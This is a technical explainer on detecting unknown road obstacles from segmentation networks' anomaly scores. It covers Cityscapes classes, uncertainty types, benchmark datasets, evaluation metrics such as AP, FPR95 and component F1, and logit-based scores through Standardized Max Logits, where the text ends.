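# Detecting unexpected road obstacles with pixel-level anomaly scores from segmentation networks

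## What a segmentation network does with an object it was never trained on

Semantic segmentation assigns each pixel of an image one class label from a fixed list. In automated driving, a neural network labels every frame from a camera on the vehicle, using classes such as road, car and person. The planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's path and speed, can use the resulting label map to determine where the road runs and what is on it.

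The camera will eventually film an unknown object, such as a lost crate or a dog, that fits none of the classes the network was trained on. The network still assigns each of its pixels one of the trained classes. Much research therefore tries to get a second map from the same network that gives each pixel an anomaly score, which is meant to be higher where the image shows an unknown object.

The AAA Foundation's *The Safety Impact of Road Debris* (2025), the newest estimate for the United States, estimates that debris was involved in about 53,000 police-reported crashes a year from 2018 to 2023, with 5,467 injuries and 72 deaths a year. National databases do not record debris, so the researchers read 901 police reports from Michigan, worked out how often a crash that looked debris-related really was, and applied those shares to the national counts. The 95% interval for deaths is therefore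 wide, at 55 to 89 a year. A camera watching the lane ahead could not have helped in all of these crashes, since in about 23,000 the object was falling from another vehicle or had just come off it. In the other 30,000 or so, a driver either hit an object in the roadway or avoided it before crashing. These crashes account for 55 of the 72 deaths, including 35 that followed an avoiding manoeuvre. The count includes dead animals on the road but not live ones.

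The same police reports show why a longer list of classes would not solve the problem. Tyres and other vehicle parts are the most common objects, at 29% of crashes, followed by cargo such as sofas, kayaks and barbecue grills, then ladders, pallets, branches and gravel. In about a fifth of the crashes, the report does not identify the object.

### From image to label

Most segmentation networks for street scenes are trained on Cityscapes, a set of photographs from 50 cities, most of them German. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Omran and colleagues) defines 30 classes for annotation and excludes those that are too rare from the benchmark, leaving 19. Cityscapes' *Dataset Overview* lists them: road, sidewalk, person, rider, car, truck, bus, train (listed as "on rails"), motorcycle, bicycle, building, wall, fence, pole, traffic sign, traffic light, vegetation,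 terrain and sky.

A network trained on these classes treats a new image in four steps.

1. Its many layers turn the image into a feature vector for each pixel, a list of numbers that describes the pixel together with its surroundings. Call it $z$.
2. A last linear step turns the feature vector into 19 logits, one raw number per class. For class $c$ the logit is $F_c = w_c \cdot z + b_c$, where the weights $w_c$ and the offset $b_c$ come from training. Mukhoti, van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation*, point out that this step is the same at every pixel, so a given feature vector yields the same logits in the middle of the image as in a corner.
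3. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{F_c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{19} e^{F_k}}$$

4. The pixel gets the label of the class with the largest logit, which is also the class with the largest probability.

The network cannot abstain at any step in this sequence. It always picks the class with the largest of 19 scores, and the softmax makes the 19 probabilities add up to one even when every class fits badly. Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) describe this in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, a benchmark for this problem, as the lack of any way to answer "none of the known categories".

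Training does not correct this either. Cityscapes has a group of labels called void for regions that are unclear or fit no other class, including animals and baby strollers. Cordts and colleagues explain that both training and evaluation ignore void pixels, so if a dog appears in a training photograph, the network receives no correction whatever it predicts for the dog's pixels. Trailers and caravans are treated the same way. The annotators had classes for them, but the benchmark does not evaluate those classes, and a network trained on the 19 evaluated classes cannot predict them.

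### One pixel of a cardboard box

Suppose a brown cardboard box lies in the lane and the network is processing one pixel on its front face. The numbers below are invented, but the arithmetic is the same as in a real network.

The pixel's feature vector reflects a flat, dull surface low in the image with asphalt all around it. In training, pixels with these features were nearly always labeled road, and no example required the network to distinguish cardboard from asphalt. So the logits might be 10 for road, 6 for sidewalk, 5 for wall, 4 for car and 0 for each of the other fifteen classes. The softmax then assigns a probability of 97% to road, just under 2% to sidewalk and less than 1% to each other class, so the network labels the pixel as road.

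That 97% is easy to misread because it only compares road with the eighteen other classes. Subtracting five from every logit would weaken the evidence for each class but leave the probabilities unchanged, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The softmax also exponentiates those differences, so a class whose logit is four higher than the runner-up's is about 55 times as probable. High confidence on unknown objects is therefore not unusual, and *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025), a survey of the field, reports that closed-list networks often produce it.

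If the network also labels the box's other pixels as road, the map shows an unbroken stretch of road. A planner that relied on this map alone would hold its lane and speed and drive into the box. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Standardized Max Logits*, make the same point about a dog, which the vehicle would not stop for if the network labelled it road. A real vehicle may carry radar or lidar that detects the object independently, though flat debris is hard for these sensors to detect.

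Wrong labels do the most damage when they replace an object with free space. If the highest logit had been for wall, the planner would have braked for the box. If it had been for car, the planner might have waited for the box to move. In both cases the map would still have shown something in the way. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) traces the first death with an assisted driving system, in May 2016, to a mistake of the more dangerous kind, in which the perception system confused the white side of a trailer with bright sky.

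### Unknown objects and road obstacles

The box is both an unknown object and a road obstacle, but the two terms mean different things. An unknown object is one that belongs to none of the training classes, wherever it is. A road obstacle is any object standing or lying on the drivable surface, whether or not the network has a class for it. For example, a broken-down car in the lane is a road obstacle from a known class, and a piano on the sidewalk is an unknown object but not a road obstacle.

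Chan and colleagues built their benchmark around this distinction, with one track for each task. They count an object as unknown only if it fits none of the 19 class definitions, so a car in a colour that the training images never showed does not qualify. Some cases are still unclear, such as whether a van or a rickshaw is a car. The obstacle track avoids this question because it covers only the road ahead and treats anything on it as an obstacle. An odd-looking patch of the road surface is not an obstacle if a vehicle can drive over it.

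Chan and colleagues call an unknown object an anomaly, but Shoeb and colleagues call it "out-of-distribution" and reserve "anomaly" for a rare member of a known class, such as an unusual type of vehicle.

To drive safely, a vehicle has to know whether the surface in front of it is free, regardless of which objects annotators chose to name. Yet most anomaly scores measure how poorly a pixel fits the training classes, which is a test for unknown objects rather than obstacles. A broken-down car fits its class well and gets a low anomaly score, so a low score alone does not mean the road is free. The ordinary label map has to identify obstacles of known classes, and the score has to identify the rest. A score can also be high for things that do not matter to the vehicle. *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Uhlemeyer and colleagues, 2023) notes that *RoadAnomaly21*,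 the image set for the benchmark's unknown-object track, has anomalies even in the sky, and *Segmenting Objectiveness and Task-awareness Unknown Region for Autonomous Driving* (2025) criticizes existing methods for flagging anomalies irrelevant to the driving task.

Some methods find the road first and classify anything inside its outline that is not road as an obstacle. Shoeb and colleagues treat it as an open question whether this is more efficient than using a segmentation network with its own anomaly score. The original difficulty remains, because if the network that finds the road labels the box as road, there is no gap in the road surface for the method to detect.

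The usual tests also obscure part of the distinction. The obstacle track counts every object on the road, but Bogdoll and colleagues observe that all the objects in it also fall outside the Cityscapes classes. A method that detected only objects outside those classes would therefore not be penalized in this track.

### Ambiguous pixels and unfamiliar ones

Flagging the pixels at which the network is unsure works less well than one might hope, because a network can be unsure for two different reasons. Kendall and Gal brought the distinction into computer vision. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the image and would remain however many training images one collected. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the network has learned, and more data of the right kind would reduce it.

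The edge of an object is the standard example of aleatoric uncertainty. A pixel where a car's bumper meets the asphalt can cover some of each, and more training on cars and roads can't determine which label is right. In the street images Kendall and Gal tested, aleatoric uncertainty was higher along object boundaries and for objects far from the camera. A box that resembles nothing in the training set is a case of epistemic uncertainty.

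The usual measure of how undecided a set of probabilities is, the entropy, picks out the wrong one of the two. It is

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

and it is zero when one class has all the probability. A bumper pixel split evenly between car and road has an entropy of 0.69 (with natural logarithms). The box pixel from the worked example, at 97% road, has 0.15. A threshold on entropy would raise an alarm at the outline of every ordinary car before it raised one for the box.

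What would separate the two cases is disagreement. Imagine many networks, all trained on the same data $\mathcal{D}$ but ending up with different weights $\theta$, and average their probabilities for an image $x$. The entropy of that average splits exactly into two parts, in the form that Shoeb and colleagues give:

$$H[Y \mid x, \mathcal{D}] = I[Y; \theta \mid x, \mathcal{D}] + \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[Y \mid x, \theta]\big]$$

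The last term is the aleatoric part, the average uncertainty within each network. The term $I$, the mutual information, is the epistemic part and measures how much the networks' predictions differ. With two networks, suppose both output half car and half road at the bumper. Their average prediction has an entropy of 0.69, and $I$ is zero. At the box, one network outputs road with certainty and the other outputs wall with certainty. The average is again an even split with an entropy of 0.69, but $I$ now accounts for all of it.

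A single network with fixed weights provides no disagreement between models to measure, so its softmax entropy contains only the aleatoric part of the uncertainty. Kendall and Gal warn that aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot identify inputs unlike the training data. Mukhoti and colleagues show an image in which a network mislabels a large patch. The softmax entropy is high only along the edges, while a measure of how common the feature vectors are in training marks the whole patch as unfamiliar. This is one of four images they chose to print, so it illustrates the effect without measuring it. Shoeb and colleagues caution that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are often strongly correlated in practice. An unfamiliar object will therefore sometimes produce high softmax entropy too.

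### One network, one pass

Engineers can measure disagreement between predictions directly, but this takes longer than a single prediction. They can train several networks and run them all (an ensemble), or run one network several times with a random part of its units switched off on each pass (Monte Carlo dropout). In 2021, Mukhoti and colleagues timed both methods on a workstation graphics card using DeepLab-v3+, then a common segmentation network. An ordinary single pass took about 275 milliseconds, an ensemble of three networks took 876, and five dropout passes took 1,577.

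At 100 km/h, a vehicle travels nearly 8 metres in the first of these times, 24 in the second and 44 in the third before the planner can react. Mukhoti and colleagues put the real-time requirement at around 200 milliseconds. Even their single pass took longer, although they had not optimised the code for speed. Newer hardware reduces all three times, but the extra passes still multiply the computation, and the vehicle's computer also has to run other tasks. Computing a score from the feature vectors or logits that the network already produces adds very little time to a single pass.

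The main alternative uses a generative model to re-create the image from the predicted labels, then flags the places where the re-creation differs from the photograph. The additional steps make it slow, which Jung et al. and Shoeb et al. both describe as a drawback for real-time use.

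## Test images and measures for road-obstacle detection

Computing an anomaly score from a single pass takes little compute, but the score is useful only if it is high on obstacles and low elsewhere. Testing this requires labelled images containing unknown objects and a measure that summarises thousands of score maps in one or two numbers. The choice of images and the choice of measure both affect which method looks best. In the 2021 benchmark by Chan and colleagues, three of the first methods tested beat plain softmax confidence on one of the two image sets and lost to it on the other.

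The test objects also have to be new to the method. Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019), in *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, point out that if the normal street images and the odd objects are both public, a developer can train a classifier to separate the two. The classifier will do well in the test, but the result won't show how it handles other objects. The benchmark therefore publishes only a small validation set, for tuning a method's settings, and keeps the larger test sets hidden.

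### Lost and Found and the two Fishyscapes sets

Lost and Found, the oldest of the common image sets, comes from the 2016 paper of the same name. Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues placed 37 kinds of object, among them a pallet, a football and a tyre, on streets in 13 different settings and filmed them from a moving car with a stereo camera. They recorded 112 sequences and labelled every tenth frame, for a total of 2,104. The test half comes from different places than the training half and has nine objects that the training half lacks. The obstacle outlines are precise, but the free-road label is coarse and the rest of the image is unlabelled. The researchers considered objects lower than 5 cm harmless and left them out of their results.

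Lost and Found uses the same camera setup as Cityscapes, so its images resemble those that a network trained on Cityscapes has already seen. Some of its obstacles are children and bicycles, which belong to Cityscapes classes, so a low anomaly score on them is correct. Chan and colleagues start from 1,203 test frames and remove those with children or bicycles, along with some that have faulty labels, which leaves 1,043 images with 1,709 obstacle components. Pinggera and colleagues list 1,068 test frames, so a result on "Lost and Found" is hard to interpret unless the paper names the version.

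Blum and colleagues made FS Lost & Found, a cleaner version of Lost & Found. They argue that distinguishing objects from the road surface is too easy a test because the textures differ so much, and that distinguishing objects from buildings and other structures is harder. So they labelled the whole image, marking each pixel as unknown object, known background or void. They also removed the children and bicycles, thinned out repetitive sequences and dropped images without an object. FS Lost & Found has 100 public validation images and 275 hidden test images from separate locations.

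The other main Fishyscapes set, FS Static, is synthetic. A program pastes objects cut from Pascal VOC, a general photograph collection, into Cityscapes validation images. The objects come from twelve classes that Cityscapes lacks, such as cow, sofa and boat. The program picks size and position at random, but places mammals more often in the lower half of the image and aeroplanes more often in the upper half. It also adjusts each object to match the look of the photograph, and adds artificial fog to some images so that nobody can find the object by comparing the image with the original. The set has 30 public images and 1,000 hidden ones.

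Pasting objects into images gives exact labels with little effort, but a method may detect traces of the pasting rather than the object. The real photographs in FS Lost & Found help check for this. Bogdoll and colleagues describe a second check, in which the organisers also paste in objects from known classes, such as cars. If a method's anomaly score rises on these objects, it is responding to the editing.

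### Road Anomaly and SegmentMeIfYouCan

All these images show streets like those in Cityscapes. For more variety, researchers collected photographs from the web. Krzysztof Lis and colleagues published a first collection, Road Anomaly, in 2019, and Chan and colleagues rebuilt it two years later as *RoadAnomaly21*. They removed poor images and those without a clear road scene, corrected labels, introduced a void label and added 68 new photographs. Results on the two sets are therefore not comparable, despite the similar names.

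*RoadAnomaly21* has 100 test images, each of a different scene, with 26 types of unknown object. The unknown objects are all animals in 59 of the images and all vehicles in 23. They range in size from 122 to 883,319 pixels, and the largest covers more than a third of its image. The annotators marked anything ambiguous or irrelevant, such as mountains, water and street lights, as void, which excludes it from scoring.

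For *RoadObstacle21*, the researchers put objects such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps on roads in Germany and Switzerland and photographed them from various distances. They took 222 of the 327 images for the benchmark and reused 105 from earlier work. The images contain 31 types of object and 388 obstacle components. Obstacles make up 0.12% of all pixels and normal road 39.08%. The remaining 61% or so lies beyond the road and is labelled void, so the scoring ignores it. A further 85 images taken at night or in extreme weather form a separate track.

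At least three people reviewed each labelled image in both sets. The images are public, but developers must upload their predictions to a server that scores them against private labels. Developers can use ten labelled images from the first set and 30 from the second to check that a method runs, but Chan and colleagues advise against tuning on them because they show too few kinds of road and object. Fishyscapes has a stricter procedure, in which developers submit a program and the organisers run it on images the developers have never seen.

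| Image set | Test images | Source of the objects | Unknown or obstacle pixels, as share of scored pixels | Test labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | 1,068 or 1,203 | placed on the road | 0.8% | public |
| FS Lost & Found | 275 | placed on the road | 0.3% | hidden |
| FS Static | 1,000 | pasted in | 2.5% | hidden |
| *RoadAnomaly21* | 100 | web photographs | 14.4% | hidden |
| *RoadObstacle21* | 327 | placed on the road | 0.3% | hidden |

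Much larger sets exist, but they use a weaker definition of "unknown". Vistas-NP, listed by Bogdoll and colleagues, has 11,167 images. Its makers left a known category, people, out of training and then treated people as the unknown objects. This method can turn any labelled collection into a test with little work, which is why the set is so large. But the held-out objects are common on real roads, and a network in use would have a class for them.

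### Average precision and FPR95

To score a method, the evaluation pools the pixels of all test images, leaving out the void ones. It flags every pixel whose anomaly score reaches a threshold $\delta$ and counts the true positives $TP$ (obstacle pixels flagged), the false positives $FP$ (normal pixels flagged) and the false negatives $FN$ (obstacle pixels not flagged). Then

$$\text{precision}(\delta) = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad \text{recall}(\delta) = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}.$$

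Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually costs precision. Average precision summarises the whole trade-off as the area under the curve of precision against recall:

$$\text{AP} = \int_0^1 \text{precision} \; d(\text{recall}).$$

FPR95 describes one point on that curve. Take the threshold $\delta'$ at which recall is 95%, and divide the normal pixels flagged there by all normal pixels:

$$\text{FPR}_{95} = \frac{FP(\delta')}{\text{number of normal pixels}}, \qquad \text{recall}(\delta') = 0.95.$$

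Higher AP and lower FPR95 are better. Both benchmarks use AP as their main pixel measure because normal pixels vastly outnumber anomalous ones. Pinggera and colleagues had instead plotted recall against the false-positive rate, which can look excellent even when most flagged pixels are false positives.

An AP value means little without the share of unknown pixels in the set, because random scores have an AP equal to that share (fourth column of the table). In the 2021 results, the plain softmax confidence has an AP of 28% on *RoadAnomaly21*, only about twice the chance level, and 15.7% on *RoadObstacle21*, about fifty times the chance level.

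A method can also do well on one measure and badly on the other. On the 30 public images of *RoadObstacle21*, one method had an AP of 90.4% and an FPR95 of 98.9%. It ranked most obstacle pixels far above the road, but scored some so low that catching 95% of all obstacle pixels meant flagging nearly all of the road. A few objects with scores similar to plain asphalt are enough to produce this pattern, because they barely affect AP but almost entirely determine FPR95.

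### What a low false-positive rate means when obstacles are rare

The lowest FPR95 on *RoadObstacle21* in the 2021 results was 0.8%, compared with 16.6% for the softmax confidence. How reliable an alarm is at these rates also depends on the ratio of normal to obstacle pixels. This set has about 326 normal pixels for each obstacle pixel, so even at 0.8%, about 2.6 normal pixels are wrongly flagged for each obstacle pixel.

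With obstacles at 0.12% of pixels and normal road at 39.08%, precision at 95% recall is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.95 \times 0.12}{0.95 \times 0.12 + \text{FPR}_{95} \times 39.08}.$$

At an FPR95 of 0.8%, precision is $0.114 / (0.114 + 0.313)$, or about 27%. At an FPR95 of 16.6%, the false-positive term rises from 0.313 to 6.49, and precision falls to 1.7%.

By the same arithmetic, an average image of 1920 by 1080 pixels has about 2,500 obstacle pixels and 810,000 pixels of normal road. At 95% recall, both methods flag about 2,400 of the obstacle pixels, but the better method also flags about 6,500 pixels of empty road, while the softmax confidence flags about 135,000, a sixth of the road surface. A method would need an FPR95 below 0.3% for most of the pixels it flagged to be obstacle pixels.

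AP and FPR95 score individual pixels, so they don't reflect how false-positive pixels are grouped. Six thousand of them could form a harmless rim around a real obstacle or sixty separate false alarms of a hundred pixels each. A planner reacts to regions, so the evaluation has to count regions as well.

### Counting components

Pixel measures can also hide missed objects. Suppose the test images show one pallet close to the car, covering 9,600 pixels, and four small objects farther off, covering 100 pixels each. A detector that flags the whole pallet and nothing else misses four of the five obstacles, but its pixel recall is 96% and its precision is 100%. Its false-positive rate at 95% recall is therefore zero, and its AP is at least 96%.

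Obstacle sizes are at least as uneven in real test sets. Obstacles in *RoadObstacle21* range from 18 to 77,435 pixels, and the largest accounts for nearly a tenth of all obstacle pixels. Small components are usually distant obstacles that the vehicle still has time to brake for, so the measure gives the least weight to the detections that would help most. Pinggera and colleagues warned about this bias in 2016 and added a second measure that weights every object equally. When they shrank the images to save computing time, the second measure showed that detection got worse, mainly for the smallest, distant objects.

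Chan and colleagues count components, where two obstacle pixels belong to the same component if they touch, corners included. For each true component $k$, let $P_k$ be all predicted components that overlap it, taken together. The usual measure of fit, intersection over union (IoU), divides the pixels that the two share by the pixels that either covers. The adjusted version, sIoU, subtracts from the union the predicted pixels that lie on other true components, whose pixels together form the set $O_k$:

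$$\text{sIoU}(k) = \frac{|k \cap P_k|}{|k \cup P_k| - |P_k \cap O_k|}.$$

The adjustment matters when objects stand close together. If a single prediction covers two boxes of 1,000 pixels each and a gap of 20 pixels between them, the ordinary IoU for either box is $1000/2020$, or just under 50%, even though the prediction marks almost exactly the area a car should avoid. The sIoU is $1000/1020$, or 98%.

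Predicted components need a measure of their own, since a false alarm overlaps no true component at all. For a predicted component $p$, let $T_p$ be the true components that it overlaps. Component precision, or PPV, is the share of its pixels that lie on real obstacles:

$$\text{PPV}(p) = \frac{|p \cap T_p|}{|p|}.$$

With a cut-off $\tau$, a true component counts as found if its sIoU exceeds $\tau$ and as missed otherwise, and a predicted component counts as false if its PPV is $\tau$ or less. These counts, now of components instead of pixels, combine into

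$$F_1(\tau) = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FN + FP}.$$

The detector that found only the pallet gets an $F_1$ of $2/(2+4)$, or 33%. The benchmark averages $F_1$ over eleven values of $\tau$, from 0.25 to 0.75. The leading method of 2021 had an AP of 85% on *RoadObstacle21*. At $\tau = 0.5$, it found 211 of the 388 components and reported 158 false ones, which gives an $F_1$ of 56%.

The detector partly marked some of those 177 obstacles. A component counts as missed even if the detector marked 40% of it, which might be enough to decide to brake. At the most lenient cut-off, the number of misses falls to 136. Slightly loose outlines also lower the scores of small objects more than those of large ones. A prediction that overshoots an 8-by-8-pixel object by one pixel on every side has an sIoU of 64%, compared with 95% for the same overshoot around an 80-by-80-pixel object. At $\tau = 0.65$, the small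 object counts as a miss and its prediction as a false alarm.

Chan and colleagues also counted the obstacles on which a method had flagged no pixels, to distinguish missed obstacles from poorly outlined ones. The missed obstacles, too, were mostly small. The low component scores therefore result partly from missed obstacles, not only from a strict way of counting.

### Counting separate objects

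A component can contain several objects. The sheep in a flock, for example, overlap in the image and form a single component, which a method can find without telling the sheep apart. Chan and colleagues consider the number of objects irrelevant because the vehicle has to avoid the whole region either way. Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues (2024) disagree in *OoDIS*, because a planner that has to predict how a scene will change needs to track each animal. Finding the whole region seems sufficient for a crate or tyre that stays where it is, but the case for separating objects is stronger for livestock and wild animals.

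OoDIS relabels FS Lost & Found, *RoadAnomaly21* and *RoadObstacle21* object by object. The 262 components of *RoadAnomaly21* become 739 objects, as some scenes contain several dozen sheep. The count for *RoadObstacle21* rises from 388 to 557, but part of that increase probably comes from extra images, since OoDIS uses 412 images of that set, which equals the 327 images plus the 85 night and bad-weather images.

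The main measure in OoDIS is also called average precision, but it is a different quantity. A method submits separate objects, each with a confidence value. A submitted object is correct if its IoU with a true object reaches a set level, and the evaluation draws the precision-recall curve over objects. AP50 uses an IoU level of 50%, and the main AP is the average over ten levels from 50% to 95%. Each object of at least 10 pixels counts once.

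Scores are far lower by this measure. The best of the three methods that Nekrasov and colleagues tested in 2024 had a mean AP of 25% and an AP50 of 43%, and its AP for small objects, those under 1,000 pixels, was 8.5%. The second-best method matched it on medium-sized objects and beat it on large ones, but had an AP of only 1.3% on small ones.

### Limits of the benchmarks

The image counts overstate how much evidence there is. The 327 images of *RoadObstacle21* show seven kinds of road, with 30 to 72 images of each, and one method's AP ranged from 43% on wet road in low sun to 99% on gravel. A different mix of roads would have given a different average. Lost and Found has more frames, but they come from video sequences, and several of the 18 test frames from one sequence look nearly identical. Even if all 388 components in *RoadObstacle21* were independent trials, the detection rate of a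 method that found half of them would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. Because the components come from few places, the true margin is wider, and a lead of two or three points on the benchmark may not reflect a better method.

Nearly every image also contains an obstacle, because the makers of these sets looked for obstacles or put them there, whereas ordinary driving is mostly on empty road. If only one frame in a thousand had an obstacle and the method with an FPR95 of 0.8% otherwise performed the same, the share of flagged pixels that belonged to obstacles would drop from 27% to about 0.04%. None of the measures in this section gives the number of false alarms per hour of driving, which is the figure an operator would want.

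Component scores, unlike AP, require a threshold, and the benchmark's default procedure picks the one that gives the best pixel-level $F_1$ on the test labels. FPR95 also relies on the test labels, since they are needed to find the threshold that gives 95% recall. In practice, an engineer has to fix the threshold before the vehicle encounters any unknown objects, and will seldom choose the best value.

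The default procedure also deletes predicted components smaller than 50 pixels in the obstacle track and 500 pixels in the other. Chan and colleagues report choosing these sizes by looking at the smallest true components, and they let participants submit their own masks instead. Without the filter, the leading method of 2021 has 758 false components on *RoadObstacle21* instead of 158, and its average $F_1$ drops from 54% to 30%. The filter can also delete correct detections, since the smallest obstacle in the set covers only 18 pixels.

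Restricting evaluation to the road surface also makes the obstacle track easier. False detections on pavements, walls or parked cars are not counted, because the evaluation uses the true outline of the road. A vehicle has to estimate that outline, and its mistakes add to those of the anomaly score. None of these measures includes distance either, though distance affects whether a detection comes in time. Bogdoll and colleagues list a later dataset, Street Obstacle Sequences, that has depth labels, but its 1,129 labelled frames come from only 20 video sequences. They also note that nobody can stage and film the truly dangerous encounters.

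Chan and colleagues warn that readers could mistake a good score for a safety guarantee, but the benchmark "cannot certify fitness for real-world deployment". The image sets are far too small to represent every kind of unknown object, and researchers can gradually fit their methods to the same few hundred images even when the labels are hidden.

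## Scores from the class outputs of an unchanged network

The simplest anomaly scores reduce the 19 logits at a pixel, or the probabilities computed from them, to a single number. They require no retraining and no images of unknown objects. Maximum softmax probability, softmax entropy, maximum logit and energy use only the outputs at that pixel. Standardized Max Logits (Jung et al., 2021) also uses a few statistics from the training images.

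### Maximum softmax probability and entropy

The oldest score flags pixels whose winning class has a low probability:

$$s_{\text{MSP}} = 1 - \max_c p_c$$

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed scoring whole images by the classifier's top class probability. Classifiers tend to give a higher top probability to images they classify correctly than to images they get wrong or images of an unfamiliar kind. They also warn that the top probability is a misleading measure of confidence on its own. The score can still be useful when the probabilities are far too confident, because AP and FPR95 depend only on how it ranks the pixels. If clear road usually gets 99.9%, a box classified as road at 97% still ranks as more suspicious than the road around it.

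Softmax entropy uses all 19 class probabilities. Suppose the top probability is 50% at two pixels. At one, a single other class has the remaining 50%, and the entropy is 0.69. At the other, the remaining 50% is spread evenly over the other 18 classes, and the entropy is 2.14. Maximum softmax probability gives both pixels the same anomaly score, while entropy gives the second a higher one. The higher score is usually right, because an even split between two classes is typical of an object's edge.

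Both scores still rank an ordinary edge as more anomalous than a box that the network confidently labels as road. Retraining can raise the entropy on unknown objects, but the scores then no longer come from an unchanged network.

### What the softmax removes

Suppose a network with three classes outputs the logits (9, 4, 2) at one pixel and (5, 0, −2) at another. The second set is the first with 4 subtracted from every number, so both pixels get the same probabilities, and the highest is

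$$\frac{e^{9}}{e^{9}+e^{4}+e^{2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-5}+e^{-7}} = 0.992.$$

Both pixels also have the same entropy, and no other function of the probabilities could separate them, but their maximum logits are 9 and 5. If the network's maximum logit is usually about 9 on objects from its training classes, the second pixel's value is unusually low.

### Maximum logit

The maximum logit score skips the softmax altogether:

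$$s_{\text{ML}} = -\max_c F_c$$

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed the maximum logit because maximum softmax probability works poorly for networks with hundreds of classes. When many classes look alike, a network divides the probability among them, so an ordinary object can get a low top probability just because its exact class is hard to pick. The results fit this explanation. They measured how often an unknown image gets a higher anomaly score than a known one. On CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in ten classes, the two methods were almost level at 90.1% and 90.2%. On Places365, a large collection of scene photographs, the maximum logit reached 86% and maximum softmax probability 76%.

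This argument carries less weight for street scenes because Cityscapes has only 19 classes. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest another that fits street scenes better. Across the edge of a car, the logit for car falls while the logit for road rises. Where the two cross, the top probability drops to about one half, but the maximum logit may stay as high as it was inside the car. In their example images, the maximum logit still marked many outlines of ordinary objects as anomalous, though fewer than the softmax score did.

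They tested the idea on two sets of driving images. StreetHazards has 1,500 test images from a simulator, with 250 different models of foreign objects, including bathtubs and helicopters. The maximum logit lowered FPR95 from 33.7% to 26.5% and raised AP from 6.6% to 10.6%. BDD-Anomaly has 810 real photographs, and its unknown objects are motorcycles, bicycles and trains, which the researchers removed from the training data. There, FPR95 fell from 24.5% to 14.0%, while AP rose only from 3.7% to 5.4%. These figures are averages over images, so they are not comparable with results that pool all pixels. Chan and colleagues criticise BDD-Anomaly for having only three kinds of unknown object and several labelling mistakes.

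### Energy

Energy combines all the logits instead of taking the largest:

$$E = -\log \sum_c e^{F_c}$$

A higher energy means a more suspicious pixel. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, derive a link between this score and the softmax:

$$\log \max_c p_c = \max_c F_c + E$$

On familiar inputs, the maximum logit tends to be high and the energy low. The logarithm of the softmax score is the sum of the two, so much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs cancels out. Liu and colleagues therefore consider the softmax score biased. In their example, a network trained on CIFAR-10 had a top probability of 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.99 for a picture of a house number, which it had never seen. The energies were −11.19 for the photograph and −7.11 for the house number.

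Liu and colleagues then tested the energy score on six collections of unfamiliar images. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the known images, the same network accepted an average of 51% of the unfamiliar ones with the softmax score and 33% with the energy score. The gain varied across collections. For textures, the network accepted fewer unfamiliar images with the energy score at that threshold, but the score separated unfamiliar from known images less well over all thresholds combined. All these tests used small whole images, so they provide little evidence about detecting distant objects in a street.

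For a network with 19 classes, energy is also close to the maximum logit, because

$$\max_c F_c \;\le\; -E \;\le\; \max_c F_c + \log 19,$$

and $\log 19$ is only 2.94. When one class dominates, the two scores are practically equal. They differ most when several classes have similar logits. An edge pixel with logits of 12 for both car and road has a maximum logit of 12 and an energy of −12.69, so energy treats it as slightly more familiar. That helps at edges, but it hurts if an unknown object resembles many classes a little.

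The table applies the four scores to three invented pixels. The box pixel comes from the earlier cardboard box example, and its highest logit is 10, for road. The edge pixel has logits of 12 for both road and car, and the clear road pixel has 13 for road and 6 for sidewalk. All other logits of these two pixels are 0. A higher score means a more suspicious pixel.

| Score | Clear road | Edge of a car | Box |
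|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − maximum softmax probability | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Softmax entropy | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| Negative maximum logit | −13 | −12 | −10 |
| Energy | −13.00 | −12.69 | −10.03 |

The first two scores rank the edge highest, and the other two rank the box highest. But the last two work only if the logits are lower on unknown objects, which ordinary training does not guarantee. Liu and colleagues argue that training pushes the energy down on training images. However, adding the same amount to all 19 logits at a pixel leaves the usual training loss unchanged, so the loss does not directly fix their overall level. Trained networks commonly produce lower logits on unfamiliar inputs, but the strength of this tendency varies from one network to another.

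### Standardized Max Logits

The range of a network's maximum logits also differs by class. Jung and colleagues plotted them by predicted class on FS Static and found that unknown objects labelled as road often had higher maximum logits than real trains labelled as train. In those cases, a single threshold for the whole image flags the train before the unknown object. They therefore compare each pixel's maximum logit with the normal values for its predicted class.

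**Class statistics.** After training, the engineer runs the network over the training images once. For every pixel $i$, the maximum logit $L_i$ and the predicted class $\hat{y}_i$ are recorded. If $N_c$ pixels have the predicted class $c$, the mean and variance for that class are

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,\hat{y}_i = c} L_i, \qquad \sigma_c^2 = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,\hat{y}_i = c} (L_i - \mu_c)^2.$$

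The calculation groups pixels by prediction, so it needs the training images but not their labels. For Cityscapes it leaves 38 numbers to store.

**Standardisation.** On a new image, each pixel's maximum logit becomes a number of standard deviations above or below the mean of its predicted class:

$$S = \frac{L - \mu_{\hat{y}}}{\sigma_{\hat{y}}}$$

The anomaly score is $-S$.

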